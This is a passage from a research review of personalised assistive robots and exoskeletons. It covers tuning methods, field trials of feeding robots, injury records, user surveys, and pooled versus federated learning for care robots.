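(time per metre ÷ usual time)² + (energy ÷ usual energy)²

so ordinary walking scores 2. A push that saved 20 per cent of the energy and left speed alone would score 1.64, while one that cut both time and energy by 10 per cent would score 1.62 and narrowly win. The squares are there to favour balanced improvements, but they don't guarantee them. A push that saved 30 per cent of the energy and made every metre take 20 per cent longer would score 1.93, which still counts as better than ordinary walking. Lakmazaheri and colleagues weighted the two terms equally because nobody knew how older people would rank them.

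With the tuned push, participants walked 8 per cent faster and used 19 per cent less energy than when the device applied no torque. They saved less energy than younger adults in similar studies and needed longer to get used to the device.

Measuring energy use from breath is slow because the body takes a couple of minutes to show the effect of a new setting. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) trained a model on existing recordings of breath and ankle movement from people walking in about 3,600 conditions. The model predicts which of two settings requires less energy, using only the settings and the ankle movement they produce. In the laboratory, it found settings as good as the breath-based method's in 32 minutes, a quarter of the usual time.

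The model needed only 44 consecutive steps to compare settings, so tuning could also happen outdoors. Ten people walked on a public pavement for an hour in short bursts while the device adjusted itself. They then used 17 per cent less energy per distance and walked 9 per cent faster than in normal shoes. That was roughly twice the benefit of a standard setting that varied only with speed. The optimiser was still improving when the hour ended.

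### A controller trained with a simulated walker

An exoskeleton can also be trained in simulation before anyone wears it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained a hip exoskeleton alongside a simulated walker with 304 muscle elements, whose build, strength and gait varied. Each had its own reward, and the two were only weakly linked because the exoskeleton's reward included the walker's reward multiplied by 0.02. The rest of the exoskeleton's reward favoured low energy use in the simulated hip muscles and smooth, modest pushes.

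The team then ran the finished controller, without any individual tuning, on eight healthy adults aged 18 to 44. This tested it with unfamiliar partners, which most of the simulation studies did not do. All eight used less energy than when they wore the device unpowered, by 18.3 per cent on average. Compared with wearing no device, they used 7.4 per cent less on average, but this difference was not statistically significant, and two of the eight used more.

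Those two figures differ because the device's own weight and stiffness raised energy use by 13.1 per cent when it was worn unpowered. If someone normally uses 100 units, wearing the unpowered device raises that to about 113, and an 18 per cent saving then lowers it to about 92. Anyone comparing exoskeleton studies therefore has to check the baseline.

| Study | Participants | Energy saving | Compared with |
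|---|---|---|---|
| Lakmazaheri and colleagues | 10 healthy adults over 65 | 19% | Device applying no torque |
| Slade and colleagues | 10 adults, outdoors | 17% per distance | Normal shoes |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8 healthy adults | 18.3% | Device applying no torque |
| Yuan and colleagues | The same 8 | 7.4%, not significant | No device |

The same eight people also tried the team's earlier controller, described in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026). It had trained with a much cruder simulated body of 26 muscles. It saved 9.1 per cent compared with no device, and all eight benefited. The more detailed simulation therefore brought no visible gain, though with so few participants this doesn't prove that the cruder one is better.

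Both controllers worked for most people, whereas simulated robots trained to scratch itches often did much worse with unfamiliar partners. A likely reason is that healthy people walk in similar ways, and the device can follow the wearer's stride through sensors on the hips and thighs. The two people who were worse off still show the weakness of using one controller for everyone, since an average energy saving of 7 per cent does not help someone whose energy use rises by 5 per cent.

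### Why one number suits walking better than washing

Energy use is an unusually convenient objective because researchers can measure it without asking the wearer any questions, and few people object to using less. Walking also repeats about once a second, so researchers can average more than a hundred strides in a two-minute trial. A bad setting usually just tires the wearer for two minutes before the optimiser tries another.

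A feeding arm has none of these advantages. If it were scored on seconds per spoonful, the optimiser would learn to rush the diner. If it were scored on how little force it put on the lips, it could do well by stopping short of the mouth, much as Clegg and colleagues' simulated robot learned to hold a hospital gown out of reach. Trying 96 settings for one spoonful each would take more than two meals of 40 spoonfuls, and a single bad setting might make the diner choke. Washing is harder still, because the robot's force readings don't measure some of what matters, such as whether the person is covered up or warm enough.

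Even in walking, a single measure doesn't capture everything a person wants. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, point out that saving energy can conflict with comfort, and that the same person may want different things at different times. Someone late for a meeting will gladly spend extra energy to get there. Lakmazaheri and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, so their method can't adjust to such changes in preference.

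Their alternative searches for a set of good compromises. It discards a setting if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining settings form the Pareto set. Suppose one setting saves 15 per cent of the energy with a comfort rating of 4, another saves 10 per cent with a rating of 6, and a third saves 9 per cent with a rating of 5. The method discards the third because the second is better on both objectives. It keeps the first two, and the choice between them depends on how much someone values energy savings relative to comfort.

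To find the set in few trials, the program keeps a running estimate of how each objective depends on the settings, and of the uncertainty in that estimate. Before each trial, it draws a new random pair of weights and searches for a setting that would do well under them, so the trials gradually cover many possible priorities. Janwani and colleagues tried this on a leg exoskeleton, measuring energy use from users' breath and having them rate comfort on a tablet. When settings from the resulting sets were retested, each user's settings largely kept their order.

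This divides the work sensibly, since a central optimiser finds the possible options and the person chooses among them. A feeding arm could do the same by offering a slower, gentler meal or a quicker one. But somebody still has to try enough settings for the optimiser to find those options. Janwani and colleagues stop before the wearer gets tired, and a frail person may tire before the optimiser has learned much.

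### Letting people choose for themselves

The most direct way to personalise a device is to let the user adjust it. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 healthy people used a thumbstick to adjust four timings in a hip exoskeleton's push while they walked on a treadmill. They continued until they were satisfied, which took 11 minutes on average.

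The settings people liked varied widely, and some timings differed by more than a fifth of a stride. With their chosen settings, people used 16.6 per cent less energy than when the device applied no torque, although nobody had asked them to save energy. Schäfer and colleagues then shifted the chosen timings by up to 8 per cent of a stride in each direction and found no significant change in energy use. If people had been searching only for the lowest energy use, these small shifts should have increased it. They were probably also considering comfort, or stopping when the setting felt good enough.

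People felt much less in control of their walking when the device helped them, even though they had chosen its settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, their sense of agency, the feeling that their movements were their own, averaged 0.80 with the device inactive and 0.49 with the help they had chosen. This suggests that choosing how a machine helps is separate from feeling in control while it helps, and that a care robot has to provide for both.

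In a 2020 study of robots that feed people, Bhattacharjee and colleagues worked with the intended users, people with mobility impairments, and found that more autonomy is not always better. Participants showed no preference for a partly autonomous robot over one that left more decisions to them. They preferred to control the robot by voice when eating alone and through a web page when eating with others, presumably because giving a robot spoken orders interrupts conversation. People with milder impairments seemed to expect more of the robot's performance.

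In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robotic hand worn on the forearm. The user and the hand make decisions at different stages. The user moves the hand near an object, and the hand decides when and how to grasp it. Once the hand announces that it has a grip, the user nods to work the tool, such as a drill or a spray bottle. The user can shake their head at any time to make the hand let go.

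In a study of 44 people using a robotic hand, the time to finish five tasks fell from 306 seconds on the first attempt to 235 on the third, with most of the improvement by the second. The hand's software did not learn from the user, so people seem to have become faster by learning how to place the hand. Participants rated their sense of control at 5.1 out of 7 and the spoken announcement of a grip at 6.1, the highest rating of any component. The study did not compare this shared control with a fully manual or fully automatic version, so it shows that people can work with shared control but not that they would prefer it.

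Koczy and colleagues compared three versions of the grasping software, one of which was more cautious about when to grasp. People completed 93.6 per cent of the tasks with the cautious version, against about 84 per cent with the other two. They also took somewhat longer with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. The cautious version and the fastest one each got 16 of 43 votes for best version, so a designer choosing one version for the average user would have had no clear favourite.

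### Asking and guessing

These results support letting people choose and correct how a robot adapts. People know things that no sensor picks up, and they can change their minds. But answering each question takes effort, and the people who need the most help may have the least energy to spare. Participants in Schäfer and colleagues' study tried between 16 and 111 settings before they were satisfied. A healthy volunteer on a treadmill may find that interesting, but few people would want to do it while trying to eat.

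The answers can also be unreliable. Of the 43 people who named a favourite version of the robotic hand, 22 chose whichever they had used last, compared with about 14 expected by chance. A care robot that asked "better or worse than before?" would have to allow for this, for example by returning to an earlier setting and asking again, which would add to the burden.

Researchers have tried to reduce the number of trials needed. *A Gait-Conditioned Human-in-the-Loop Optimization Framework* uses a model of how leg muscles respond to a knee exoskeleton to guide the search for settings. In five healthy adults, two rounds of guided tuning reduced muscle activity by an amount within 1.3 percentage points of what four ordinary rounds achieved. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead lets the wearer's preferences direct the optimiser.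 Compared with walking without the device, the resulting settings reduced energy use by 8.6 to 13.0 per cent in three tasks, but by only 4.5 per cent on an 800-metre outdoor walk.

A robot can learn how often to ask questions. Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained the part of a robot that decides what to say or do next while helping someone find an object at home. The robot might ask what the person is looking for, check a location, or open a drawer. It practised on a simulated user built from recordings of older people and nursing students doing the same task together. The team added misunderstandings so that the robot would learn to recover from them.

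The robot loses one point for every action and gains two for finding the object. It loses two points if it runs out of turns and 50 if it checks something the user has not yet mentioned. Because a question loses the same one point as any other action, the robot learns to ask only when the answer is likely to save a later step. This is a reasonable rule for finding a cup. In personal care the consequences are less even, because a needless question is a small nuisance but failing to ask whether the water is too hot could burn someone.

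Twelve healthy adults tested the system on a real two-armed robot in 75 trials and found the object in 96 per cent of them. The success rate with an earlier, hand-built version was 85.7 per cent. Most of this improvement probably did not come from reinforcement learning, because the two decision-making components were almost equally accurate, at 97.8 and 96.9 per cent. The new system made errors in recognising speech and pointing much less often. The team did not have individual results for the seven people in the earlier study, so they had to assume how those results were spread.

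The breakdown of errors is more useful than the comparison. The robot responded wrongly to 46 of 469 things that people said or did, and only seven errors came from its learned policy. Most of the others began with a misheard word, a misread gesture or something the person did. However well a robot chooses its questions, it also has to understand the answers, and older or ill people may speak less clearly than these volunteers did.

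### Feeding, cooking and washing

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, describe E²-CARE, a system that adjusts a robot's ready-made skills to the room, the tool in its hand and the people nearby. A person states their preferences in plain language, and a language model turns these and the situation into soft constraints, such as not blocking a diner's view of the television. The robot follows these where it can. Programmers set the hard constraints, which the robot must always obey, such as a minimum distance from people while it is cutting food.

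The hard constraints work through a function h that measures the safety margin. For distance,

h = actual distance − minimum distance

and the controller requires that h never falls faster than a limit that shrinks along with h. If the limit equals the margin itself each second, a robot arm 20 cm outside the forbidden zone may approach at up to 20 cm per second, one at 5 cm may approach at 5, and one at the boundary may not approach at all. At every instant, the software looks for the motion closest to what the skill intended that still satisfies the rule.

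The robot has to enter the forbidden zone to feed someone, so for the last part of a bite the system switches to a different controller. This controller limits force by yielding to contact, and the system makes an emergency stop if the force exceeds a threshold. Direct contact, the most delicate part of the task, therefore depends more on force sensing than on the constraints that are the system's main novelty.

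Five people aged 20 to 26 took part in each real-world scenario. When two different robot arms fed them with other people present, they rated E²-CARE significantly higher for safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction than the same robot without constraints. The unconstrained version was easy to beat, because in simulation it often moved dangerously close to people or hit them. The team sensibly left it out of the cooking scenario, where the robot held a knife, so there is no comparison for the high ratings E²-CARE received there.

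The team tested washing and grooming only in simulation, and the robot did worst at washing. During bed bathing, it met all its constraints 65.9 per cent of the time, compared with 96.1 per cent when feeding someone who was watching television. The range given in the paper's text, 82.8 to 96.1 per cent, leaves out both bathing scenarios. Giving the robot perfect information about the scene raised the bed-bathing figure only to 73.5 per cent, so better cameras would close less than a quarter of the shortfall from 100 per cent. Some constraints may be hard to meet together when a robot arm has to reach around a body in bed.

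The language model also missed about one in ten of the constraints that human annotators had listed. Such an omission is tolerable if the robot blocks someone's view of the television, but it matters more if it concerns the direction of a knife blade. The paper's example of hard constraints for cutting does not include the blade's direction. If that is a soft constraint, the robot may relax it, or the language model may omit it entirely.

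### When the robot is wrong about the person

All these systems contain some assumption about how people behave, and a common one is that people mostly do what is best for them. In its usual mathematical form, the *noisily rational* model, the probability of an action rises with its expected reward R:

P(action) ∝ exp(θR)

The number θ measures how consistently the person chooses better actions. At θ = 0 they choose at random, and when θ is large they almost always choose the best action. But no value of θ makes a worse action more likely than a better one.

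*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) shows why the noisily rational model fails when outcomes are uncertain. Offered a certain $100 or an 80 per cent chance of $130, many people take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. The noisily rational model always predicts that most people will gamble. A risk-aware model allows for people misjudging odds. If someone treats an 80 per cent chance as if it were 70 per cent, the gamble feels worth only $91, and taking the $100 makes sense.

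The team tested both models on a robot arm that stacked cups with people. The risk-aware robot predicted that its partners would make the cautious choice and kept out of their way. People finished the task more efficiently with it and preferred working with it. Nobody in that study was receiving care, but the same error could happen when a robot feeds someone. A woman who once choked may refuse a spoonful that is almost certainly safe, and a robot without the risk-aware model might treat her refusal as a random movement and offer the spoon again.

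A robot can also misjudge whether the person is paying attention. In a doctoral thesis at the University of the West of England, *Quantifying Human-Robot Interaction by Developing a Measure for Safe Collaboration*, Camilleri (2023) tested this with a robot that puts a jacket on people. The robot followed a fixed path modelled on how people help each other dress, so the person had to move each arm into a sleeve at the right moment. Eighteen adults aged 18 to 34 each went through the procedure 30 times.

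| Condition | Failed dressings |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 2 of 180 |
| Memorising letters on a screen | 41 of 180 |
| Fire alarm and unexpected questions | 9 of 180 |

A dressing failed when the person missed the moment to put an arm in. The memory task always came after ten undisturbed dressings, so practice should have reduced the failures, but they rose twentyfold. Only two people got through the memory task without a failed dressing, and they made the most mistakes with the letters.

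The last row probably understates the effect of distractions. Camilleri writes that each participant had two. If that means two across all ten dressings, there were 36 distractions, and nine of them, or one in four, led to a failure. That is about the same rate as under the memory task.

Participants still described the robot as predictable, useful and secure. They filled in this questionnaire only once, after all three parts, so their answers can't show how trust changed between parts. But the answers do show that people can rate a robot well after it has repeatedly failed to dress them, perhaps because they blamed themselves. Developers who rely on satisfaction scores could therefore miss such failures.

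In the thesis, Camilleri concludes that predicting where an arm will go is not enough, because a prediction based on cooperative movement is wrong once the person stops cooperating. Camilleri proposes that the robot also measure how well the person's movements match its own, and reconsider whether to continue if the mismatch grows. This seems a good safeguard, provided the robot first learns how the person ordinarily moves, because a tremor could otherwise be mistaken for a mismatch.

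### Who was missing from the laboratory

Except in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, the participants were mostly healthy, and many were young. Extending the results to patients is risky because patients might benefit more or less than these participants did. Lakmazaheri and colleagues' older volunteers benefited less than younger ones. According to *Effects of Bilateral Assistance for Hemiparetic Gait Post-Stroke*, earlier ankle exoskeletons had very mixed effects on people who had had a stroke, partly because some could not make full use of the help. *Mechanics and energetics of post-stroke walking aided by a powered ankle exoskeleton* cites one such device that strengthened the push from the weak ankle but did not reduce the energy people used to walk.

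Other results after stroke are better. In *Effects of a soft robotic exosuit on the quality and speed*, a soft wearable device improved walking speed and quality within a single session, and the people who walked worst improved most. *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics* (2026) also cites a 2026 study by Pruyn and colleagues in which a portable hip exoskeleton improved stroke survivors' walking economy. Developers therefore have to test each device with the people who will use it, because disability does not always reduce the benefits seen in healthy people.

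Healthy young adults need about three hours of practice to adapt fully to an ankle exoskeleton, and older people may need more. A shorter trial measures people who are still learning, and it cannot show whether they later grow careless, lose patience or stop using the device. It also provides little evidence about sore skin after weeks of daily contact, or about how well a robot works as an illness progresses.

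Cognitive impairment is the largest gap in these studies, because the methods depend on memory and attention. Users have to remember one setting to compare it with another, know that a nod will start a tool, or remember that they and the robot are looking for a cup. Camilleri's memory task gives only a faint idea of what might happen. Well-educated adults under 35 missed the sleeve in almost a quarter of attempts when they had four letters to remember. Their memory task ended with the experiment, and they knew throughout that the robot was trying to put a jacket on them. Someone with dementia may not know that, and may pull away because a machine has taken hold of their clothes.

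## Use in homes and care facilities

Most assistive robots in daily use in late 2026 learn little or nothing from the person they help. Research teams have taken more adaptive robots into homes, canteens and a hospital ward, but usually for a few days and with an engineer in the room.

### What people use today

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) lists only two commercial feeding robots from the past two decades that are still on the market: Obi, at about $8,600, and Neater Eater, at $6,500. Both stand on a table and repeat programmed movements. They can't detect food or faces, so someone has to position the plate and the diner correctly. Nanavati and colleagues suspect that other models disappeared because fixed movements missed food, dropped it or strained people's necks.

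Robotic arms on wheelchairs can do more, but mainly because their users steer them. *Court ruling provides robotic arm as device for Webster man with quadriplegia* (Craig, 2026) describes how Devin Hamilton uses a joystick to make a Jaco arm open cabinets, feed him, shave him and twist the lids off pill bottles. Such arms can cost more than $50,000. A New York state agency refused to pay for Hamilton's, so he had to go to court.

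Robots that talk, remind and deliver are also in regular use. Some German care facilities now have social robots that chat with residents and remind them to take their medicine, according to Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026). Hospitals use robotic carts such as Aethon's TUG to carry medicines, meals and linen. Stretch 4, the robot that prompts a man with dementia to eat and drink, is still in a university pilot. His wife contacted the laboratory because the couple could not find enough home carers, ABC News reported.

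### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues built a feeding robot from a Jaco arm, for about $50,000, and designed it with two people who have quadriplegia. The diner taps a piece of food on a live camera image, and the arm spears it and brings it to the mouth. The arm abandons a movement near the face if the force on the fork exceeds 1 newton. One small part of the system learns on site. This program predicts from a bite's appearance which of seven ways to spear it will work best, then updates its predictions after each attempt.

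Six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with the feeding robot on a university campus. The fork picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts. Users solved 47 problems themselves through the app, although nearly half of those came from one man whose phone kept showing pop-ups. Researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move a plate or restart software. A typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

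One of the co-designers, who has a high spinal cord injury, then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. In half of those meals, the arm picked up at least 80 per cent of the bites by itself. Otherwise he took over some of the work. When reflections from his forehead interfered with the face detector, a carer put a cap on him. To keep the fork away from his eyes when the detector still failed, he changed the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork straight to his mouth, a solution the designers had not anticipated.

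An occupational therapist judged that the user had gone from being fully dependent at meals to needing only supervision. He could eat while watching television but not while working, because using the robot took too much of his attention. He also thought it reasonable for his carers to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long.

In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested a feeding robot that also gives drinks and helps with mouth wiping. Two care recipients used it at home for six meals over four days, after each had a practice meal. *RAF-HI* describes the first use of a feeding robot on a hospital ward, with two patients on a spinal injury floor. The robot had to fit the ward's mealtimes and cleaning rules.

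| System and place | Users | Meals | Researcher interventions | Bites picked up | Bites delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanavati and colleagues, campus | 6 | 6 | 24 | 75% | 94 to 100% |
| Jenamani and colleagues, homes | 2 | 6 | 18 | 87% | 92% |
| *RAF-HI*, hospital | 2 | 8 | 36 | 88% | 87% |

The teams may have counted interventions differently, but all three needed between 3 and 4.5 per meal. At that rate, someone who ate three meals a day with such a robot would need help with it roughly 9 to 14 times. Many of the causes were mundane. In the FEAST study, a damaged marker on a mug handle caused four interventions, and a recurring network fault caused seven.

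The hospital robot picked up food about as reliably as FEAST, but its users had a much worse experience. They scored its mental and physical workload at 43 out of 100, above the usual benchmark of 37, and gave it a failing grade for usability. FEAST's users scored its workload at 22 and 7, but they had been helping to design the robot for more than two years, so they were unusually well prepared and probably well disposed towards it. Success rates for individual bites are therefore a poor guide to whether a new patient would want to use a feeding robot.

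Researchers also did work that a household would have to take over. Before each new FEAST scene, they entered the table height and the expected position of the diner's head, which the robot used in its safety checks. If a carer entered the wrong table height, the check would still run, but its protection would be based on that wrong height.

*WAFFLE* (2025) built on FEAST by using wearable sensors to judge when a diner was ready for a bite. In earlier tests, the robot stopped just before reaching people because they opened their mouths in anticipation. For the next study, with two people in their own homes, the team had the robot finish its approach once it was within 5 cm of the mouth. This prevents the unwanted stops, but the timing system cannot respond if the diner changes her mind in the last 5 cm. She would have to rely on FEAST's other protections, such as its emergency stop button.

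Longer trials have begun. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, one of FEAST's developers, told a conference in October about a feeding robot that spent a month in a home. A month is long enough for a user to get bored with adjusting settings, but five days may not be.

### Letting users change the robot

Before building FEAST, Jenamani and colleagues asked 21 care recipients what they would want to change about a feeding robot. Their answers fell into 46 types of request, and people often wanted opposite things. One wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until it neared their head, while another had to eat slowly because of a breathing tube in the throat. One wanted the robot to choose bites during conversation, while another felt that pressing a switch and then waiting took control away. Someone with a progressive disease wanted to keep updating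 the robot as the disease advanced.

The team judged that FEAST could handle 36 of the 46 types, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' robot. Users type or speak a request, and a language model turns it into a change to the robot's *behaviour tree*, a branching plan of actions and checks. The model can make only certain kinds of change, and software checks each one before it takes effect. Users can then ask the robot what it will do.

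After one user asked to end each drink by pressing a button, the language model applied the button to the fork and the mouth wiper too. The user had to question the robot about its settings and correct the mistake over several rounds. The mistake was harmless because the language model could change how a drink ended but could not, for instance, remove the limits on where the arm may go. Among these field studies, the safest form of adaptation seems to be letting people change a robot freely within limits they cannot change.

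FEAST still requires a lot from the user. The same person set the robot to continue automatically after 100 seconds, then spent a dinner with company watching the countdown. A robot can therefore follow someone's stated preference exactly and still make her feel rushed. FEAST also sometimes mistook her leaning forward to drink for a nod and pulled the cup away too soon, so she switched to a button. A person with dementia might not have worked out why this was happening.

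### Mobile and social robots at home

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a trial in the California home of Henry Evans, a man with quadriplegia. Researchers brought a PR2, the two-armed robot that Clegg and colleagues used for dressing, to test whether he could feed himself yogurt without help from them or his carers. He used three on-screen buttons, for scooping, wiping and feeding. Nanavati and colleagues put the cost of the system at $400,000, so few people could have bought one.

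*Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) tested a four-legged robot at home with one user, on tasks he could not do by himself. For some tasks the robot moved into position on its own and then he took over, while for others he steered it throughout. He needed a short time to get familiar with the objects before most tasks, and here again the user did most of the learning.

A robot can also learn new tasks from the people who provide care. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), nurses, therapists, relatives and friends of older people visited a research home at Georgia Tech three times to teach a pair of robot arms by demonstration. On the last visit they invented their own tasks. The researchers also examined whether the teachers could predict how well the robot would perform, which someone needs to be able to do when deciding whether a newly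 taught robot may approach a patient.

*Co-STAR* (2026) placed social robots in the homes of nine people with dementia to lead conversation and mental exercises, with one session planned each day for a week. The participants completed 31 sessions, about half the number planned. Technical failures such as power loss and unstable internet connections affected eight sessions.

One woman completed only one session, which lasted over an hour, because she preferred to spend time with her visiting grandchildren. Yet she was one of four participants who asked to keep the robot for longer. Inferring her preferences from how often she used the robot would have suggested that she did not like it.

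Robots are difficult to fix in private homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, note that a care home usually has staff who can reset a device, while a household may have only an older person and an occasional visitor. They recommend measuring false alarms per day and recovery time after faults, as well as accuracy. They also want every adaptation to be reversible, with a clear way to pause or reset it. Long studies must allow for novelty wearing off, as *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) notes, so good results in the first week are weak evidence of how well a robot will work in the sixth month.

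### What injury records show

The best data on injuries come from robots that help people walk, mostly in supervised rehabilitation. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* reports about 17 adverse events per 100 people who trained in stationary walking robots, which hold the patient over a treadmill or moving footplates. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence, whether or not the device caused it. The most common were soft-tissue problems such as reddened skin, abrasions, open sores and bruises. Muscle and joint injuries and pain were also common.

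Wearable exoskeletons cause similar problems and occasionally break bones. In one feasibility study, *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, a participant who had passed the safety screening broke both heel bones after three sessions. The study also cites an estimate that 3.4 per cent of exoskeleton users suffer a fracture. Bones below a spinal cord injury become thin, and the person may not feel them break. An exoskeleton that adapted to comfort ratings might therefore fail to detect a fracture.

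A control group shows how many of these events would have happened anyway. In the randomised trial *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, 12 of 78 people in the exoskeleton group had a serious adverse event, compared with 14 of 83 who received standard care. The researchers linked only two of the study's 11 fractures to the exoskeleton. Both happened without a fall, when people first stood and stepped, and may have begun as undiagnosed older fractures. The team then added foot X-rays to the screening and recorded no more device-related fractures.

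Without a control group, a device's measured adverse event rate depends heavily on someone's judgement about what caused each event. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a study of the ABLE exoskeleton, recorded 81 adverse events in 242 sessions, none of them serious. That is 33 events per 100 sessions, or about three if only the eight events that assessors attributed to the device are counted.

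Many studies report nothing about harm. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found information on adverse effects in only 36 of 87 studies. If all the studies were the same size, leaving out the other 51 would give a rate of harm 2.4 times as high as assuming they had none, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

Even published falls are hard to count. That review says three patients fell in one study, two while learning to use crutches and one because of programming errors. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes what appears to be the same study, but attributes two people's falls to programming errors and the third's to faulty crutches. It also counts more than 13 falls in total, all caught by an overhead tether. Anyone trying to improve the exoskeleton needs to know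 whether its software made one person fall or two.

*Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a review of 38 studies, found that most harms were mild and tended to occur when people first wore a device or when training became more intense. An adaptive robot that raises its own settings adds more of these increases in intensity, so it should probably make them in small steps and while someone is watching.

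### Why the US database cannot give a rate

The US Food and Drug Administration's public database, MAUDE, collects reports of suspected harm from medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that manufacturers, distributors and the facilities that use the devices must report, while patients and clinicians may do so voluntarily. One search for exoskeletons in MAUDE and published studies, summarised in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, found malfunctions, damage to skin and other tissue, and two cases of broken bones.

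Those reports show what can go wrong but not how often. The rate of harm would be

reports ÷ (share of harms that people report × number of uses)

and MAUDE supplies only the reports. Suppose it holds ten injury reports for a feeding arm. If people used the arm 100,000 times and reported every injury, it injured someone once in 10,000 uses. If they used it 10,000 times and reported one injury in ten, the rate was one in 100. The same ten reports fit both.

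Researchers sometimes have to ask the manufacturer how many devices are in use, as they did for *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of an implant for repairing blood vessels. Having that number doesn't solve under-reporting. MAUDE also covers only medical devices, so a companion robot sold as a consumer product would not normally appear in it.

Records for powered patient lifts have the same weakness. The Food and Drug Administration has warned that falls from patient lifts have caused head injuries, fractures and deaths, but a warning is not enough to calculate a rate either. Staff also often leave lifts unused. *Barriers and Facilitators for the Use of Patient Lifts by Healthcare Workers*, a review of 57 articles, found that lack of time, missing equipment and awkward storage were among the main reasons. If a patient falls or a nurse hurts her back while lifting by hand,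 the injury does not appear in the lift's record, even though a lift that was easier to use might have prevented it.

### What care recipients and carers want

The Korea Daily reported two surveys that Kyung Hee University conducted in August and September 2026. Among 104 people aged 65 or over living in the community, 41.3 per cent worried that a care robot would be hard to use, 31.7 per cent worried about robots touching their bodies, and 29.8 per cent feared that fewer people would visit. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer. Difficulty of use was the most common of these worries, which counts against systems that people must keep adjusting.

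These older people most wanted a safety check while they used the bathroom or bathed, which 32.7 per cent chose. A robot can hardly provide this without sensing them in the bathroom, which intrudes on their privacy. It would be less intrusive if it processed the data itself and sent out only an alarm. MammoBot's thermal sensors also show that a robot can track an undressed person without an ordinary camera.

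The other survey asked 115 nursing-home workers. They found moving residents the most burdensome part of the job, and the help they most wanted, at 39.1 per cent, was a robot that walks with people and supports them to prevent falls. This involves touching people, which nearly a third of the older group feared. The two surveys covered different people and settings, so they don't prove a conflict, but a care home that bought robots on its staff's advice alone could easily create one.

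According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, people may also disagree about data, with clinicians wanting detailed recordings and residents wanting strict limits on what the robot stores and shares. They suggest keeping summaries instead of raw data and showing visibly when a sensor is on. An adaptive robot makes it harder to limit data, because it learns to treat a resident better from the details she may most want to delete, such as how she flinches or refuses food.

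### One model for every home, or learning that stays there

A manufacturer with robots in thousands of homes can train them in three main ways. It can *pool* recordings from every home, train one model and send it to all the robots. It can let each robot learn *locally*. Or it can use *federated learning*, in which each robot trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, which a server averages into a new shared model.

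| | Pooled | Local | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings leave the home | Yes | No | No, but the changes can reveal something about them |
| Robots learn from rare events in other homes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One bad update can reach every home | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fit to an unusual user | Poor if she is rare in the data | Good if she provides enough data | Poor unless part of the model stays local |

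The strongest argument for sharing what robots learn is that it helps them handle rare events. Suppose a dangerous kind of choking happens once in 10,000 meals. A robot that serves three meals a day in one home would encounter it about once in nine years. Ten thousand such robots would together encounter it about three times a day, and a correction could reach all of them within hours.

By the same arithmetic, an update that caused one new failure in 10,000 meals would cause three a day across the fleet. Trying the update in 100 homes first would help catch common faults but could miss rare ones. A month's trial would cover 9,000 meals, with a 41 per cent chance that this failure would not occur in any of them. The manufacturer therefore needs a quick way to restore the old version, and each update reopens the question of whether the robot is safe.

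Federated learning mainly addresses privacy. In the standard method, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017, the server combines the robots' models as

shared model = (n₁/N) × model₁ + (n₂/N) × model₂ + …

where n₁ is the number of examples from the first home and N is the total. McMahan and colleagues tested it on image recognition and text prediction. It still worked when most devices held pictures of only two of the ten digits, but it needed many more rounds of training. Homes differ in a similar way, since one robot may see only tremor and another only weakness.

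Averaging does little for someone with unusual needs. Suppose the model's only setting is the pause before the spoon approaches, and 9,999 diners do best with one second while one woman needs four. With equal amounts of data from each home, the shared setting would be 1.0003 seconds. Her recordings would stay private, but the spoon would still arrive too soon for her. The model changes that a device sends can also leak information. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images from such changes alone, so a manufacturer needs further protection, such as encryption that reveals only the total across many homes.

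Direct comparisons of these arrangements in care robots are lacking, but Slade and colleagues' exoskeleton is a close parallel. It used a model trained on other people's recordings to tune itself to each walker, and it beat a standard setting. This is a good template, in which the pooled model supplies general knowledge and a small part that stays on the device learns about the individual. Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot could choose among its seven ways of spearing food like this, since it can see whether the food is on the fork and a wrong choice usually means only a missed bite.

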